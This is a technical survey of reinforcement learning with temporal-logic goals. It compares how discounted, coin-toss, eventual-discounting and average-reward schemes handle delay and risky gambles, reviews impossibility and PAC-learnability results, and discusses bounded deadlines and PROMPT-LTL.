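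Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) quantify a similar choice in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Action A leads to an accepting state that the agent then revisits every two steps. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. If each visit earns 1 and each step multiplies later rewards by γ, then, counted from the first possible visit, A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and B is worth α/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A is worth 50.3 and B is worth 60, so the agent chooses a 60% chance of success over certain success.

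B scores higher whenever α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold as 1/2, which is the limit of this expression as γ approaches 1. Lowering γ raises the threshold, but it stays below 1 for every γ above 0, so the discounted reward still favors some gambles.

This reward penalizes delay twice, first for the wait before the agent's first accepting visit and again for every gap between later visits. The second penalty causes the problem in these examples, since it makes a policy that succeeds slowly score as if it mostly failed. It also reverses the ranking in Hahn and colleagues' earlier example. With γ = 0.99, the policy that is certain to accept every ten steps earns about 10.5, while the one with a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step earns 50.

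### A coin toss at each accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues remove both charges by turning the Büchi goal into a reachability goal. They add a winning sink state t to the product. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1, and otherwise goes where it went before. The agent's only aim is to reach t. Their later reward machines use the same device in their second phase, where accepting transitions may end the run with a bonus.

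On a trace with N accepting transitions, the agent reaches t with probability 1 − ζᴺ, which is 1 if N is infinite. This probability depends on the number of accepting transitions but not on the time between them, so an agent that takes one every million steps scores the same as an agent that takes one at every step. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, A is worth 1 and B is worth α, whatever ζ is.

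The reduction can still overrate a policy that takes many accepting transitions and then fails. Hahn and colleagues prove that this error becomes harmless when ζ is close enough to 1. For a given memoryless policy, let a be its probability of satisfying the Büchi goal, let p(ζ) be its probability of reaching t, and let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its final component. The proof has three steps:

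1. A run that satisfies the goal takes infinitely many accepting transitions, so it reaches t with probability 1. Therefore p(ζ) is at least a.
2. A run that would fail can reach t only through the accepting transitions it takes before it settles. Therefore p(ζ) is at most a + (1 − ζ)f.
3. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is smaller than δ for every policy, no inferior policy can overtake the best ones.

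So if ζ is above some threshold, any policy that is best at reaching t is also best at satisfying the original goal. If some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every ζ works, because a policy reaches t with probability 1 only if it satisfies the goal with probability 1.

The "deferred" experiment tests this when a learner has to estimate the values. The model has 41 states, and the agent chooses once between two chains. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a component with none. The second has no accepting transitions along the way but ends in a component that satisfies the goal. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each and averaged five runs for each value of ζ.

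When ζ was low, the false tie mentioned earlier left the satisfaction probability at 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimate for the bad chain fell, and once the learner could tell the two chains apart, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the bad chain kept falling and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

By the theorem, the good chain scores higher for every ζ, but the difference can be too small for a learner to detect. If the bad chain has 20 accepting transitions, its exact score is 0.999999 for ζ = 0.5, 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999. The experiment therefore supports a high ζ, but it provides little evidence about delay because the agent has no opportunity to wait.

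On 21 models, including both counterexamples above, the probabilities the learner found agreed with those of an exact model checker. But a high ζ makes rewards rare. With ζ = 0.9999, an agent needs 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches t. An episode of 80 steps has less than a 1% chance of ending in a reward, even if every transition is accepting.

### Two discount factors

To keep Q-learning from getting stuck at a wrong solution, Bozkurt and colleagues give rewards directly at accepting states and use two discount factors:

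| State | Reward | Discount on everything later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Not accepting | 0 | γ |

Both factors are below 1, with γ closer to 1 than γ_B. An agent that visits accepting states at every step earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1, which is the highest possible value.

The scheme can be understood as a game with two coins. At each accepting state, the agent wins with probability 1 − γ_B. At every other state, it loses with probability 1 − γ. If neither happens, the run continues. The value of a policy equals its probability of winning. The losing coin adds a penalty for delay to what would otherwise be the coin-toss reduction with ζ = γ_B.

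A policy that satisfies the goal should almost always win, so the losing coin must come up much more rarely than the winning one. Bozkurt and colleagues express this as a condition on how the two factors approach 1:

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

Suppose an agent visits an accepting state every ten steps forever. If γ_B and γ are both 0.99, its value at an accepting state is 0.10, so the scheme has the same fault as the ordinary discount. Raising γ to 0.99999 while keeping γ_B at 0.99 increases the value to 0.99.

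Under this condition, they prove that the value of every policy converges to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. In a run that satisfies the goal, the average gap between accepting visits is finite, and the losing coin becomes too rare for those gaps to matter. A run that fails makes only finitely many accepting visits, and the chance of winning on one of them approaches zero as γ_B also approaches 1. Since there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a threshold for γ above which the policy with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability.

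Because γ stays below 1, Q-learning also converges to a unique solution. The penalty for delay therefore helps the agent learn, even though it isn't part of the goal.

At a fixed γ, an agent may still accept some risk of failure to save time. In Bozkurt and colleagues' first case study, a robot on a grid has to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carries a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell, and the robot learned to take a safer route. With their discount factors, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the short route would have the higher value only if it saved more than about 22,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, saving 23 steps would be enough.

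The other case study includes an "eventually" goal. A robot must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and if the baby wakes up, the robot must eventually notify an adult. The formula sets no deadline for the notification, but the robot learned to take the shortest path to the adult, as one would expect when every step before the next accepting visit slightly lowers the value.

### Discounting only at accepting visits

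Voloshin and colleagues propose "eventual discounting", which gives a reward of 1 at each accepting state and discounts by γ only there. The first accepting visit earns 1, the second γ, the third γ² and so on, however much time passes between visits. They reason that the average time an agent takes to return to an accepting state is irrelevant as long as it does return.

A trace with N accepting visits earns (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives 1 − γᴺ, the value of the coin-toss reduction with γ in place of ζ. Hahn, Perez and colleagues had already made this connection in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020). To fix the late rewards of their earlier method, they kept the coin toss but gave the agent a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, whether or not it ended the run.

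The run continues past i accepting transitions with probability ζⁱ. Tossing the coin therefore gives the same expected reward as never ending the run and multiplying the next reward by ζⁱ. The expected total, multiplied by 1 − ζ, equals the probability of reaching t in the original version. (One sentence of the theorem reverses this relation, but the equation and the proof are correct.) Both versions thus rank policies the same way, but the learner now receives its first reward at the first accepting transition instead of after an average of 1/(1 − ζ) of them.

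Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) suggest the same rule in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* as one way to tune a discount. They apply a factor below 1 where the agent earns a positive reward and 1 everywhere else.

What Voloshin and colleagues add is a bound that holds for any fixed γ. Let O be the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on its failing runs. The policy that maximizes the eventually discounted reward then falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

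2 · log(1/γ) · O.

If failing runs make at most 20 accepting visits on average, the loss is at most 0.40 with γ = 0.99 and at most 0.04 with γ = 0.999.

The bound is useless if O is infinite. Suppose a policy stays in an accepting loop but leaves for a dead end with probability ε at each step. It makes about 1/ε accepting visits before it fails, so O is infinite if the designer allows such policies for every positive ε. Voloshin and colleagues remark that such a policy could look like a success "until the heat death of the universe". They avoid the problem in finite MDPs by considering only deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many.

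Removing the discount between visits also brings back the wrong solutions to the Bellman equations. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the start, action α leads to an accepting state that loops forever, and action β leads to a non-accepting state that does the same. Any value solves the equation for the non-accepting state, so a learner could assign it 2, above the accepting state's correct value of 1, and choose β.

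Xuan and colleagues prove that the equation for a given policy has only one solution, the correct one, if the value is fixed at 0 in every component that the policy never leaves and that contains no accepting state. A follow-up, *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024), studies repeated updates under the same condition. If the estimates in those components start at 0, each update for that policy keeps them at 0.

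In the button machine, this condition gives "always wait" its correct value of 0, but it does not help an agent that compares single actions.

### The charge for delay in the button machine

Suppose "done" first holds at step n, so n = 2 if the agent presses at once. The agent spends the first n steps in non-accepting states of the product. It is in (W, q0) for n − 1 steps and in (D, q0) for one more, because the automaton registers "done" one step late. Every later step is an accepting visit.

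The first four columns of values below show each scheme's values for this machine. The last column is for a Büchi goal where the agent makes an accepting visit every ten steps forever, with the value measured from one of those visits. The ordinary discount, γ, and ζ are all 0.99, γ_B is 0.9, and each scheme is scaled so that its highest possible value is 1.

| Scheme | n = 2 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Never | Visit every ten steps |
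|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per visit, ordinary discount | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Two discount factors | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss with a reward per visit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eventual discounting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two schemes have the same value, γⁿ, for the button machine. They differ only when non-accepting steps come between accepting visits, as in the last column. Both give the agent a reason to press immediately, because each additional wait multiplies the value by γ.

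The other three schemes give 1 for every finite n. For F done, their value equals the satisfaction probability exactly, for any ζ and, in eventual discounting, for any γ, because the number of accepting visits is either zero or infinite. Like that probability, the value doesn't depend on delay, so pressing and waiting are tied again.

The two-discount scheme breaks the tie, but the advantage of pressing immediately shrinks as the scheme becomes more accurate. With γ = 0.99, pressing immediately is worth about 0.01 more than pressing one step later. With γ = 0.99999, the difference is about 0.00001, and an error of that size in the learner's estimates could make waiting look better. The convergence theorem requires γ to approach 1, and the difference approaches zero as it does.

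Training can give an agent a reason to hurry even when the scheme doesn't. Voloshin and colleagues run each episode for a fixed number of steps, T. Their policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy using the rewards that followed each action, counts only the rewards received by then. With T = 200 and γ = 0.99, an agent that presses at once collects 0.86 of the maximum and one with n = 100 collects 0.63. With T = 2,000, both collect nearly all of it. So an agent trained with eventual discounting may well act promptly, but because of the length of its episodes rather than the goal it was given.

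The tie-breaking rule also matters. Hasanbeig and colleagues allow policies that choose uniformly at random among all actions with the highest expected return, the same rule that Hahn and colleagues use.

### Charging for delay on purpose

Some designers want delay to reduce the agent's return. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a single agent to follow many LTL instructions, including ones unseen in training. They point out that eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that eventually satisfies F a, however many steps it takes. Because they consider efficiency important in practice, they go back to a reward of 1 for each accepting visit and discount every step.

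In one of their examples, an agent must visit a blue region and then a green one, F(blue ∧ F green). An agent that completes one subtask at a time may choose a blue region far from green, though another might give a shorter route overall. Both routes satisfy the formula, so eventual discounting cannot favour the shorter one, but ordinary discounting can.

Jackermeier and Abate accept that their policies may not maximise the probability of satisfying the goal, though they expect that probability to remain high in general. How reasonable this is depends on the goal. For F a, the agent makes an accepting visit at every step once it has succeeded, so the discount trades the probability of success only against the time needed to reach a. For a Büchi goal, the discount also favours frequent visits, and the risk-reward problem returns. An agent that must patrol two regions forever could choose a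 shorter circuit with some risk of permanent failure over a longer, safe one.

In the paper's reported results, the agent outperforms earlier methods in both satisfaction probability and efficiency across a range of environments. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, which also includes a new way of representing instructions, but it does not rule out bad trades in environments built like riskReward.

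### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made these schemes easier to use but hasn't settled whether delay should be penalized. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies a two-discount scheme to signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for real-valued signals whose operators can carry time limits. It derives both discount factors from a single parameter r. The agent earns r at an accepting location of the automaton, and the discount is 1 − r there and 1 − r² elsewhere. Bozkurt and colleagues' limit condition holds automatically, because r²/r = r, which goes to 0 as r does.

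The paper explains the weaker discount by noting that visits to non-accepting locations are irrelevant to the Büchi condition. But these visits still lower the value. In the button machine the value is (1 − r²)ⁿ, so at n = 100, r = 0.1 gives 0.37, the same as in the table, and r = 0.01 gives 0.99.

With the richer logic, the expected return is in general only a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. The two match if the automaton is limit-deterministic in a suitable way, but it is not known whether every formula of signal temporal logic has such an automaton.

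Chang and Bansal learn reachability without a discount. Their method is useful for all omega-regular goals because the coin toss turns each one into a reachability goal that a learner can simulate. Their algorithm stores one number for each state and action, whereas a method that learns a model may need one for each state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 4,000 numbers instead of up to 4 million.

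However, this combination does not penalize delay. The coin toss also does not remove the loops that their convergence proof excludes. It adds an exit to t from every end component that contains an accepting transition, but the waiting loop in the button machine has no accepting transition, so it remains closed.

Translations into long-run average reward have the same indifference. Wagner and colleagues observe that if the agent can never leave the target and earns 1 for each step there, the probability of reaching the target equals the average reward. In the button machine, that average is 1 for every finite n.

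Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, makes the more practical objection that existing schemes with a guarantee of optimality need too many samples, and that it is unclear how a designer should choose the parameters on which the guarantee depends. Shao's own scheme uses a counter to vary the reward at accepting states and allows a discount factor of 1 elsewhere. The coin-toss theorem illustrates the difficulty with parameters. To find a safe value of ζ, the designer needs to know how much the policies differ in satisfaction probability and how many accepting transitions a failing run can take, but an agent usually has to learn because nobody knows the environment that well.

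## What no fixed discount and no finite sample can guarantee

Suppose an agent can pursue F done in two ways. It can gamble, which achieves the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes it permanently impossible, or it can take a slow route that is certain to achieve the goal after 100 steps. The slow route is better because its satisfaction probability is 1. But an agent that receives a reward of 1 for success and discounts by γ at each step compares 0.9 with γ¹⁰⁰. With γ = 0.99, the slow route is worth only about 0.37, so the agent gambles. It takes the slow route only if γ is above 0.9^(1/100), which is about 0.99895.

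Raising γ fixes this case but not every case. A longer route, or a gamble with better odds, moves the threshold closer to 1:

| Length of the certain route | γ needed to refuse a 0.9 gamble | γ needed to refuse a 0.99 gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.99895 | 0.99990 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.999895 | 0.999990 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.9999895 | 0.9999990 |

For any γ below 1, the agent will gamble if the certain route is long enough. With γ = 0.99999, it takes the 0.9 gamble whenever the certain route is longer than about 10,500 steps.

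A different kind of discount would have the same problem. Suppose a designer scores each run by when it succeeds and gives failures 0. If success at step 1 scores 1 and success at step 2 scores 0.9999, then a gamble that succeeds at step 1 with probability 0.99995 beats certain success at step 2. An agent that maximizes its expected score will accept some risk of failure to save time, unless the score ignores time or rewards delay.

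### Why no reward function works in every environment

A cleverer reward function might still avoid the problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies this possibility. It defines a translation as a computable procedure that takes what the designer knows in advance (the states, actions, starting state, labels and goal) and outputs a reward function and a discount factor. The procedure does not use the transition probabilities, because the agent has yet to learn them. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximizes the discounted reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal.

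No translation into discounted reward preserves optimality for reachability goals, even if the rewards can depend on the agent's whole history. The proof uses the earlier example with states s0 to s3. The "direct" action now reaches the target with probability p, and the "slow" action leads to the waiting state s2, which the agent leaves with probability ε at each step.

1. Suppose p = 1 and ε = 0. The direct action always succeeds and the slow one never does, so the direct action must score higher by some margin m.
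2. Because of the discount, everything after some step t adds up to at most half of m.
3. Now make ε positive, but so small that the agent almost never leaves the waiting state within t steps, and lower p to just below 1. The scores barely change, so the direct action still scores higher. But the slow action now succeeds with probability 1, and the direct action does not.

Under the simplest reward function, which gives 1 on reaching the target, the slow action is worth γε/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) times as much as certain success by the direct action. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this ratio is about 0.09, so the agent prefers a 10% chance of quick success to certain success later. Raising γ to 0.99999 corrects that choice, but if ε is one in a million, the ratio is again about 0.09.

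The discounted score fails because it changes smoothly with ε, while the slow action's probability of satisfying the goal jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as ε is positive. Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model of the environment is still nearly the best in the real environment. Reachability lacks this robustness, which discounted reward has. If the agent believes p = 0.999999 and ε = 0.000001 when actually p = 1 and ε = 0, it will choose the slow action and never succeed.

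### Thresholds that depend on the environment

The coin toss of Hahn and colleagues and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues both come with proofs of optimality, but the proofs apply only past a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities. Each environment has a high enough value that works, just as each entry in the table above has its own γ. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a single choice that works for all environments. Alur and colleagues note that people in practice pick a large default.

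The theorem covers translations that leave the environment unchanged, whereas the coin toss adds a winning state. Alur and colleagues also consider reductions that alter the environment, as long as a learner can simulate each altered step with at most one real step. Such a reduction is robust if policies close enough to optimal in the altered environment are nearly optimal in the original. They prove that no such reduction to discounted reward can be robust, but leave open whether a non-robust one could preserve exactly optimal policies.

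Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result as "ruling out any reduction between the two problem classes", which is more than Alur and colleagues prove. The reductions their proof leaves open may not help much in practice, since an agent that learns from samples usually ends up with a nearly optimal policy at best.

### Two environments that a finite sample cannot separate

A designer would also like to know in advance how much training is enough. The usual guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. In every environment, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend only on ε, δ, the goal and the numbers of states and actions. Learners with PAC guarantees exist for discounted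 reward.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL goal has such a learner exactly when the goal is finitary. A goal is finitary if there is a fixed number H such that any two traces that agree for the first H steps either both satisfy the goal or both violate it. "Done within ten steps" is finitary, but F X, G X, GF X and FG X are not.

Their counterexample for F h uses two environments. The first is the one described earlier, where one action leads to the target h and the other to the dead end q. The second is the same except that the two actions are swapped. In both, each action moves the agent out of its starting state g with probability p and otherwise leaves it there. Always choosing the right action reaches h with probability 1, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in.

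The argument has three steps:

1. Until the learner sees a move out of g, both environments explain its observations equally well.
2. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. For ε below 1/2, no policy can therefore be within ε of the best in both. A learner that has seen no move out of g has at most a 1/2 chance of returning a good policy in at least one of them.
3. After N samples, the chance of having seen no such move is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In at least one environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2.

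To keep this failure probability at or below δ, the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 22 samples for p = 0.1, 2,302 for p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. In each case, the environment has three states and two actions. A small enough p makes any number of samples the designer calculates from the permitted quantities insufficient. The bound applies even to a learner that can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

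Yang and colleagues extend the result to every non-finitary goal. For each one, they find a trace that repeats some stretch forever, even though a different continuation after any number of repetitions would reverse the outcome. For F done, waiting forever is such a trace, because it violates the goal but the agent could still have succeeded after any number of waits. The property that permits endless postponement therefore also prevents a finite-sample guarantee.

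The result also holds for "always" goals, written G X. The trace with X at every step plays the same role there, because X could always fail at a later step. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC learner exists for safety goals as a class. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it applies to each non-finitary formula separately.

Yang and colleagues also tested fifteen learners, each pairing one of five reward schemes for LTL goals with one of three standard learning algorithms. The schemes included those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues. On the two-action environment, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and gave the learners up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best rose from 0 towards 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of p required many more samples. The theorem already implied that no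 fixed number of samples would be enough. The experiment shows that existing methods have this problem even in a very small environment with ordinary probabilities.

For finitary goals, the number of samples grows quickly with H. Yang and colleagues derive an upper bound from an existing algorithm, with one term proportional to H³/ε² and another proportional to H⁴/ε. Doubling H can therefore multiply the bound by up to sixteen, before counting the extra automaton states a longer formula may need.

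### What a learner would need to know

In the two-environment example, the learner lacks only a lower bound on p. With one, it could calculate how many tries make it unlikely to miss every exit from g, as in the earlier test for hidden exits. Several PAC algorithms rely in this way on knowing the smallest transition probability.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead uses a measure of time called the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually enters a closed set of states, where it stays forever and keeps visiting every state. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed set twice. The ε-recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies. A run of this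 length usually shows where the agent will spend the rest of its time.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, uses T as follows:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. An action tried fewer than k times is "unknown", and the algorithm assumes that it leads straight to success.
2. It computes the best memoryless policy for this optimistic model and follows it for T steps from the start.
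3. It updates the counts and repeats until the policy can no longer reach an unknown action within T steps. It then returns that policy.

The optimistic assumption makes the agent explore, because an unknown action looks better than any known action that might fail. Perez and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the returned policy is within 6ε of the best. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the usual quantities. The designer has to supply T, but not a map of which transitions are possible.

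A known smallest probability gives an upper limit on T, though often a very loose one. In the two-environment example with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the true recurrence time is about 2,300 steps. The formula of Perez and colleagues,

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_minⁿ), where n = |S| is the number of states,

gives about 18 billion, because it allows for a run that has to make a different unlikely move in every state.

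T also limits how late an agent is likely to succeed. Suppose the agent follows a deterministic memoryless policy on the product for F X. Once its run has entered a closed set, X has either already happened or never will, so the chance that the agent succeeds only after T steps is at most ε. The goal still has no deadline, but the environment and the restriction to memoryless policies together impose an approximate one. In the button machine, for example, the only successful policy of this kind is to press at once.

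In 2024, Svoboda and colleagues based a PAC guarantee on the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps to the target on runs that reach it. In the two-environment example, this distance is 1/p under the best policy, so anyone who knows it can compute p.

A designer might know such a quantity for a simulator or a well-understood machine, but Palasamudram and colleagues point out that these quantities are typically unknown for an unfamiliar environment. Yang and colleagues mention another option, a best-effort algorithm that stops after a set time and reports how far from optimal its policy might be. The reported distance can be 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy.

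### Guessing the unknown quantity

Palasamudram and colleagues deal with an unknown smallest transition probability by guessing it. At stage k, their reachability algorithm sets the assumed smallest transition probability, the tolerance and the failure probability all to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates the environment, builds a partial model and extracts a policy.

The guesses eventually become good enough:

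1. Once 1/2ᵏ is no larger than the true smallest probability, the PAC guarantee applies to each stage. If that probability is 0.001, this happens at stage 10.
2. As in the coin-toss proof, there is a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once the tolerance is smaller than this gap, a nearly optimal policy must be exactly optimal.
3. From then on, the failure probabilities halve at each stage, so their sum is finite. It follows, by a standard result called the Borel–Cantelli lemma, that with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

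With probability 1, the algorithm therefore returns only optimal policies from some stage on. This guarantee has the form FG X, where X is "the current policy is optimal", so no finite record can confirm or refute it. A user who stops at stage 9 does not know whether the policies became optimal for good at stage 3 or would have done so only at stage 30.

Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound on the gap in terms of the number of states, the number of actions and the denominators of the transition probabilities. For the two-environment example with p = 1/1000, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴², so the tolerance would not fall below it until stage 138. The true gap is 1, because one action always succeeds and the other always fails. The worst-case bound is therefore a poor guide to how long learning takes here.

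The experiments were more encouraging. Palasamudram and colleagues ran nine standard benchmarks ten times each, with a limit of 36 hours per run. The learned policies' success probability settled at a median of stage 2. At that stage, the algorithm assumes a smallest probability of 1/4. Even if this is correct, the theory guarantees only a policy within 0.25 of the best, with 75% confidence. The learned policies were much better than that. The experimenters could tell because they knew the benchmarks' true values, but someone training an agent in an unfamiliar environment would not know them. The implementation also makes practical adjustments to the algorithm in the proofs.

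The method also works for omega-regular goals other than reachability, because any such goal reduces to reaching the states from which success is certain. Finding these states requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The guarantee for Chang and Bansal's algorithm, described earlier, also holds only in the limit.

### Moving to average reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) had earlier obtained a guarantee in the limit by dropping the discount. They translate goals into long-run average reward, which does not shrink when success comes late.

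For reachability, such a translation is simple. Alur and colleagues use a machine with memory that gives a reward of 0 at each step until the target appears and 1 at every step from then on. The expected average reward is then exactly the satisfaction probability. In the slow-or-risky choice, the gamble has an expected average reward of 0.9 and the certain route has 1, so the agent correctly chooses the certain route, however long it is.

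The memory is essential, as an example from Le and colleagues shows. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home, it can stay or drive to the station, from which it returns home. A successful car may stay home for any number of steps before its one visit, but it stays home forever afterward, so its average reward equals the reward for staying home. A car that never visits the station gets the same average. Therefore, no reward that depends only on the current move can separate success from endless postponement, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A reward machine that counts visits solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

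Repeated goals are harder, because average reward can also favour frequent success over certain success. Alur and colleagues prove that no single finite reward machine that reads only labels works for GF b in every environment. Any such machine that gives "b forever" a higher average reward than "b never" also gives "b forever" a higher average reward than b occurring infinitely often but rarely enough. In some environments, the agent must then choose between rare b's for certain and constant b's with a small risk of permanent failure. If the risk is small enough, an agent that maximises average reward takes it.

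Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine designed for the particular states and actions of an environment could do better, and Le and colleagues prove that it can. In the simpler version of their construction, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The construction has three parts:

1. Form the product of the environment and an automaton for the goal.
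2. Find accepting end components with exactly one action per state. An agent that follows those actions keeps making accepting visits forever. Larger components can contain loops without accepting visits, so rewarding mere presence in them would be a mistake.
3. Set the rewards so that a run earns a long-run average of 1 only if it eventually commits to one of these simple components.

The agent receives reward for steps between accepting visits as well as for the visits themselves, so the frequency of visits no longer matters. The full construction also does not need the assumption about which transitions are possible, and preserves optimal policies for every omega-regular goal.

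Le and colleagues learn the resulting average-reward task by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. They prove that the value of the learned policies converges to the best possible. In the slow-or-risky choice, if γ were 1 − 1/2ᵏ at stage k, the agent would gamble through stage 9 and take the 100-step route from stage 10 on. If the route took 10,000 steps, the agent would switch at stage 17. The designer doesn't need to know the threshold, because the discount factors eventually exceed it.

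No translation to average reward can restore a finite-sample guarantee, since average reward isn't PAC-learnable either without further assumptions. Palasamudram and colleagues also criticise this approach because Le and colleagues provide no implementation, and because one can learn little from discount factors about how the environment affects the speed of learning. The guarantee that Palasamudram and colleagues give is stronger in one respect, because under it the learned policies are exactly optimal from some stage on, whereas convergence in value allows every learned policy to fall slightly short.

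### Goals for an agent with a single lifetime

Kazemi and colleagues (2022, 2025) use average reward for agents that learn over one uninterrupted lifetime. They assume that the environment is communicating, so early mistakes can be repaired, and that the goal is absolutely live. A mistake could still leave the automaton in a state from which it can no longer accept. Absolute liveness lets the automaton restart at any time, because the whole trace satisfies the goal if the part after the restart does. A penalty for each restart discourages the agent from restarting forever.

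They prove that, under these assumptions, average-reward learning can find policies with the highest satisfaction probability without resetting the environment. They also report better results than discounted methods on their benchmarks. The assumptions exclude the slow-or-risky choice, because a failed gamble there can't be undone. The result also depends on comparing only policies that are memoryless on the product, which excludes the earlier agent that keeps interrupting ever longer stretches of a.

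Average reward ignores any finite delay, so it removes the incentive to gamble but also gives the agent no incentive to hurry. If an agent in the button machine waits a million steps before pressing and earns 1 at every step afterwards, its average is about 0.5 after two million steps and 0.999 after a billion. Its long-run average is 1.

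## Deadlines and uniform bounds

The most direct way to stop an agent from postponing forever is to write a deadline into the goal. Let F≤k done mean that "done" holds now or at one of the next k steps. LTL can already express this. F≤2 done is short for done ∨ X(done ∨ X done), and a larger k only adds more nested X's.

The deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If "done" is false at every step from 0 (the start) through k, no continuation can make the trace satisfy F≤k done, so every violation shows at step k. A violation of the repeated goal G(request → F≤k grant) shows k steps after the first request that is not granted in time. Henzinger (1992) writes in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that "bounded response" has many characteristics of safety, although response without a time limit is a classical liveness property.

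Henzinger defines safety relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. This matters when events carry real-valued timestamps. Suppose a grant is due within one second, and the agent waits at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 of a second, and so on forever. The grant never comes, but no finite record shows a violation because every step happens before the deadline. Assuming that time eventually passes every limit rules out such traces. This assumption holds automatically in an MDP where each step takes one unit of time.

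Metric temporal logic attaches time limits to the temporal operators. For example, G(request → F[2,5] grant) means that every request receives a grant between 2 and 5 time units later. When time advances in whole steps, this is again shorthand for nested X's. With real-valued time, the logic can also require one event to occur exactly one time unit after another, and no algorithm can decide every question about the full logic over infinite timed traces. A common fragment bans single-point intervals such as [1,1].

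An agent with a deadline has to know how much time is left, so the designer adds a counter to the state. In the button machine with k = 3, the state W splits into (W, 3), (W, 2), (W, 1) and (W, 0). Each wait lowers the counter by one, and an agent in (W, 0) has failed. If one grant answers all pending requests, a single counter is enough even when requests overlap, because the oldest request has the earliest deadline.

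### Limits without a number

A deadline of k steps can multiply the number of states by k + 1. That is one reason why designers avoid deadlines, according to Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2009), in *From liveness to promptness*. Another is that k may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, or may change when the system does. Designers therefore write F done when they really mean F≤k done for some k that they don't know or that would be too large to use. (Heim and Dimitrova, in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications*, work on the problem of size.)

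Between "eventually" and a stated deadline there are two intermediate requirements, which the following table illustrates with requests and grants:

| Requirement | Behaviour that meets it but not the next one |
|---|---|
| Every wait is finite | One trace with waits of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps |
| Each trace has its own limit | A system with infinitely many traces, where the only wait on trace n lasts n steps |
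| One limit covers all traces | A system whose longest wait is 50 steps, when the deadline is 10 |
| The wait is at most k, for a stated k | |

Kupferman and colleagues designed the logic PROMPT-LTL to express the requirement that one limit cover all traces. It adds an operator Fₚ, "prompt eventually", to LTL. A system satisfies a formula if there is a single k such that all its traces satisfy the formula once F≤k replaces every Fₚ. Promptness can matter even within a single trace. If an event has to recur and the waits for it keep getting longer, no single limit covers them all. Kupferman and colleagues remark that promptness plays no role for a single trace, since an event that has happened always happened after some finite wait, but this is right only for an event that has to happen once.

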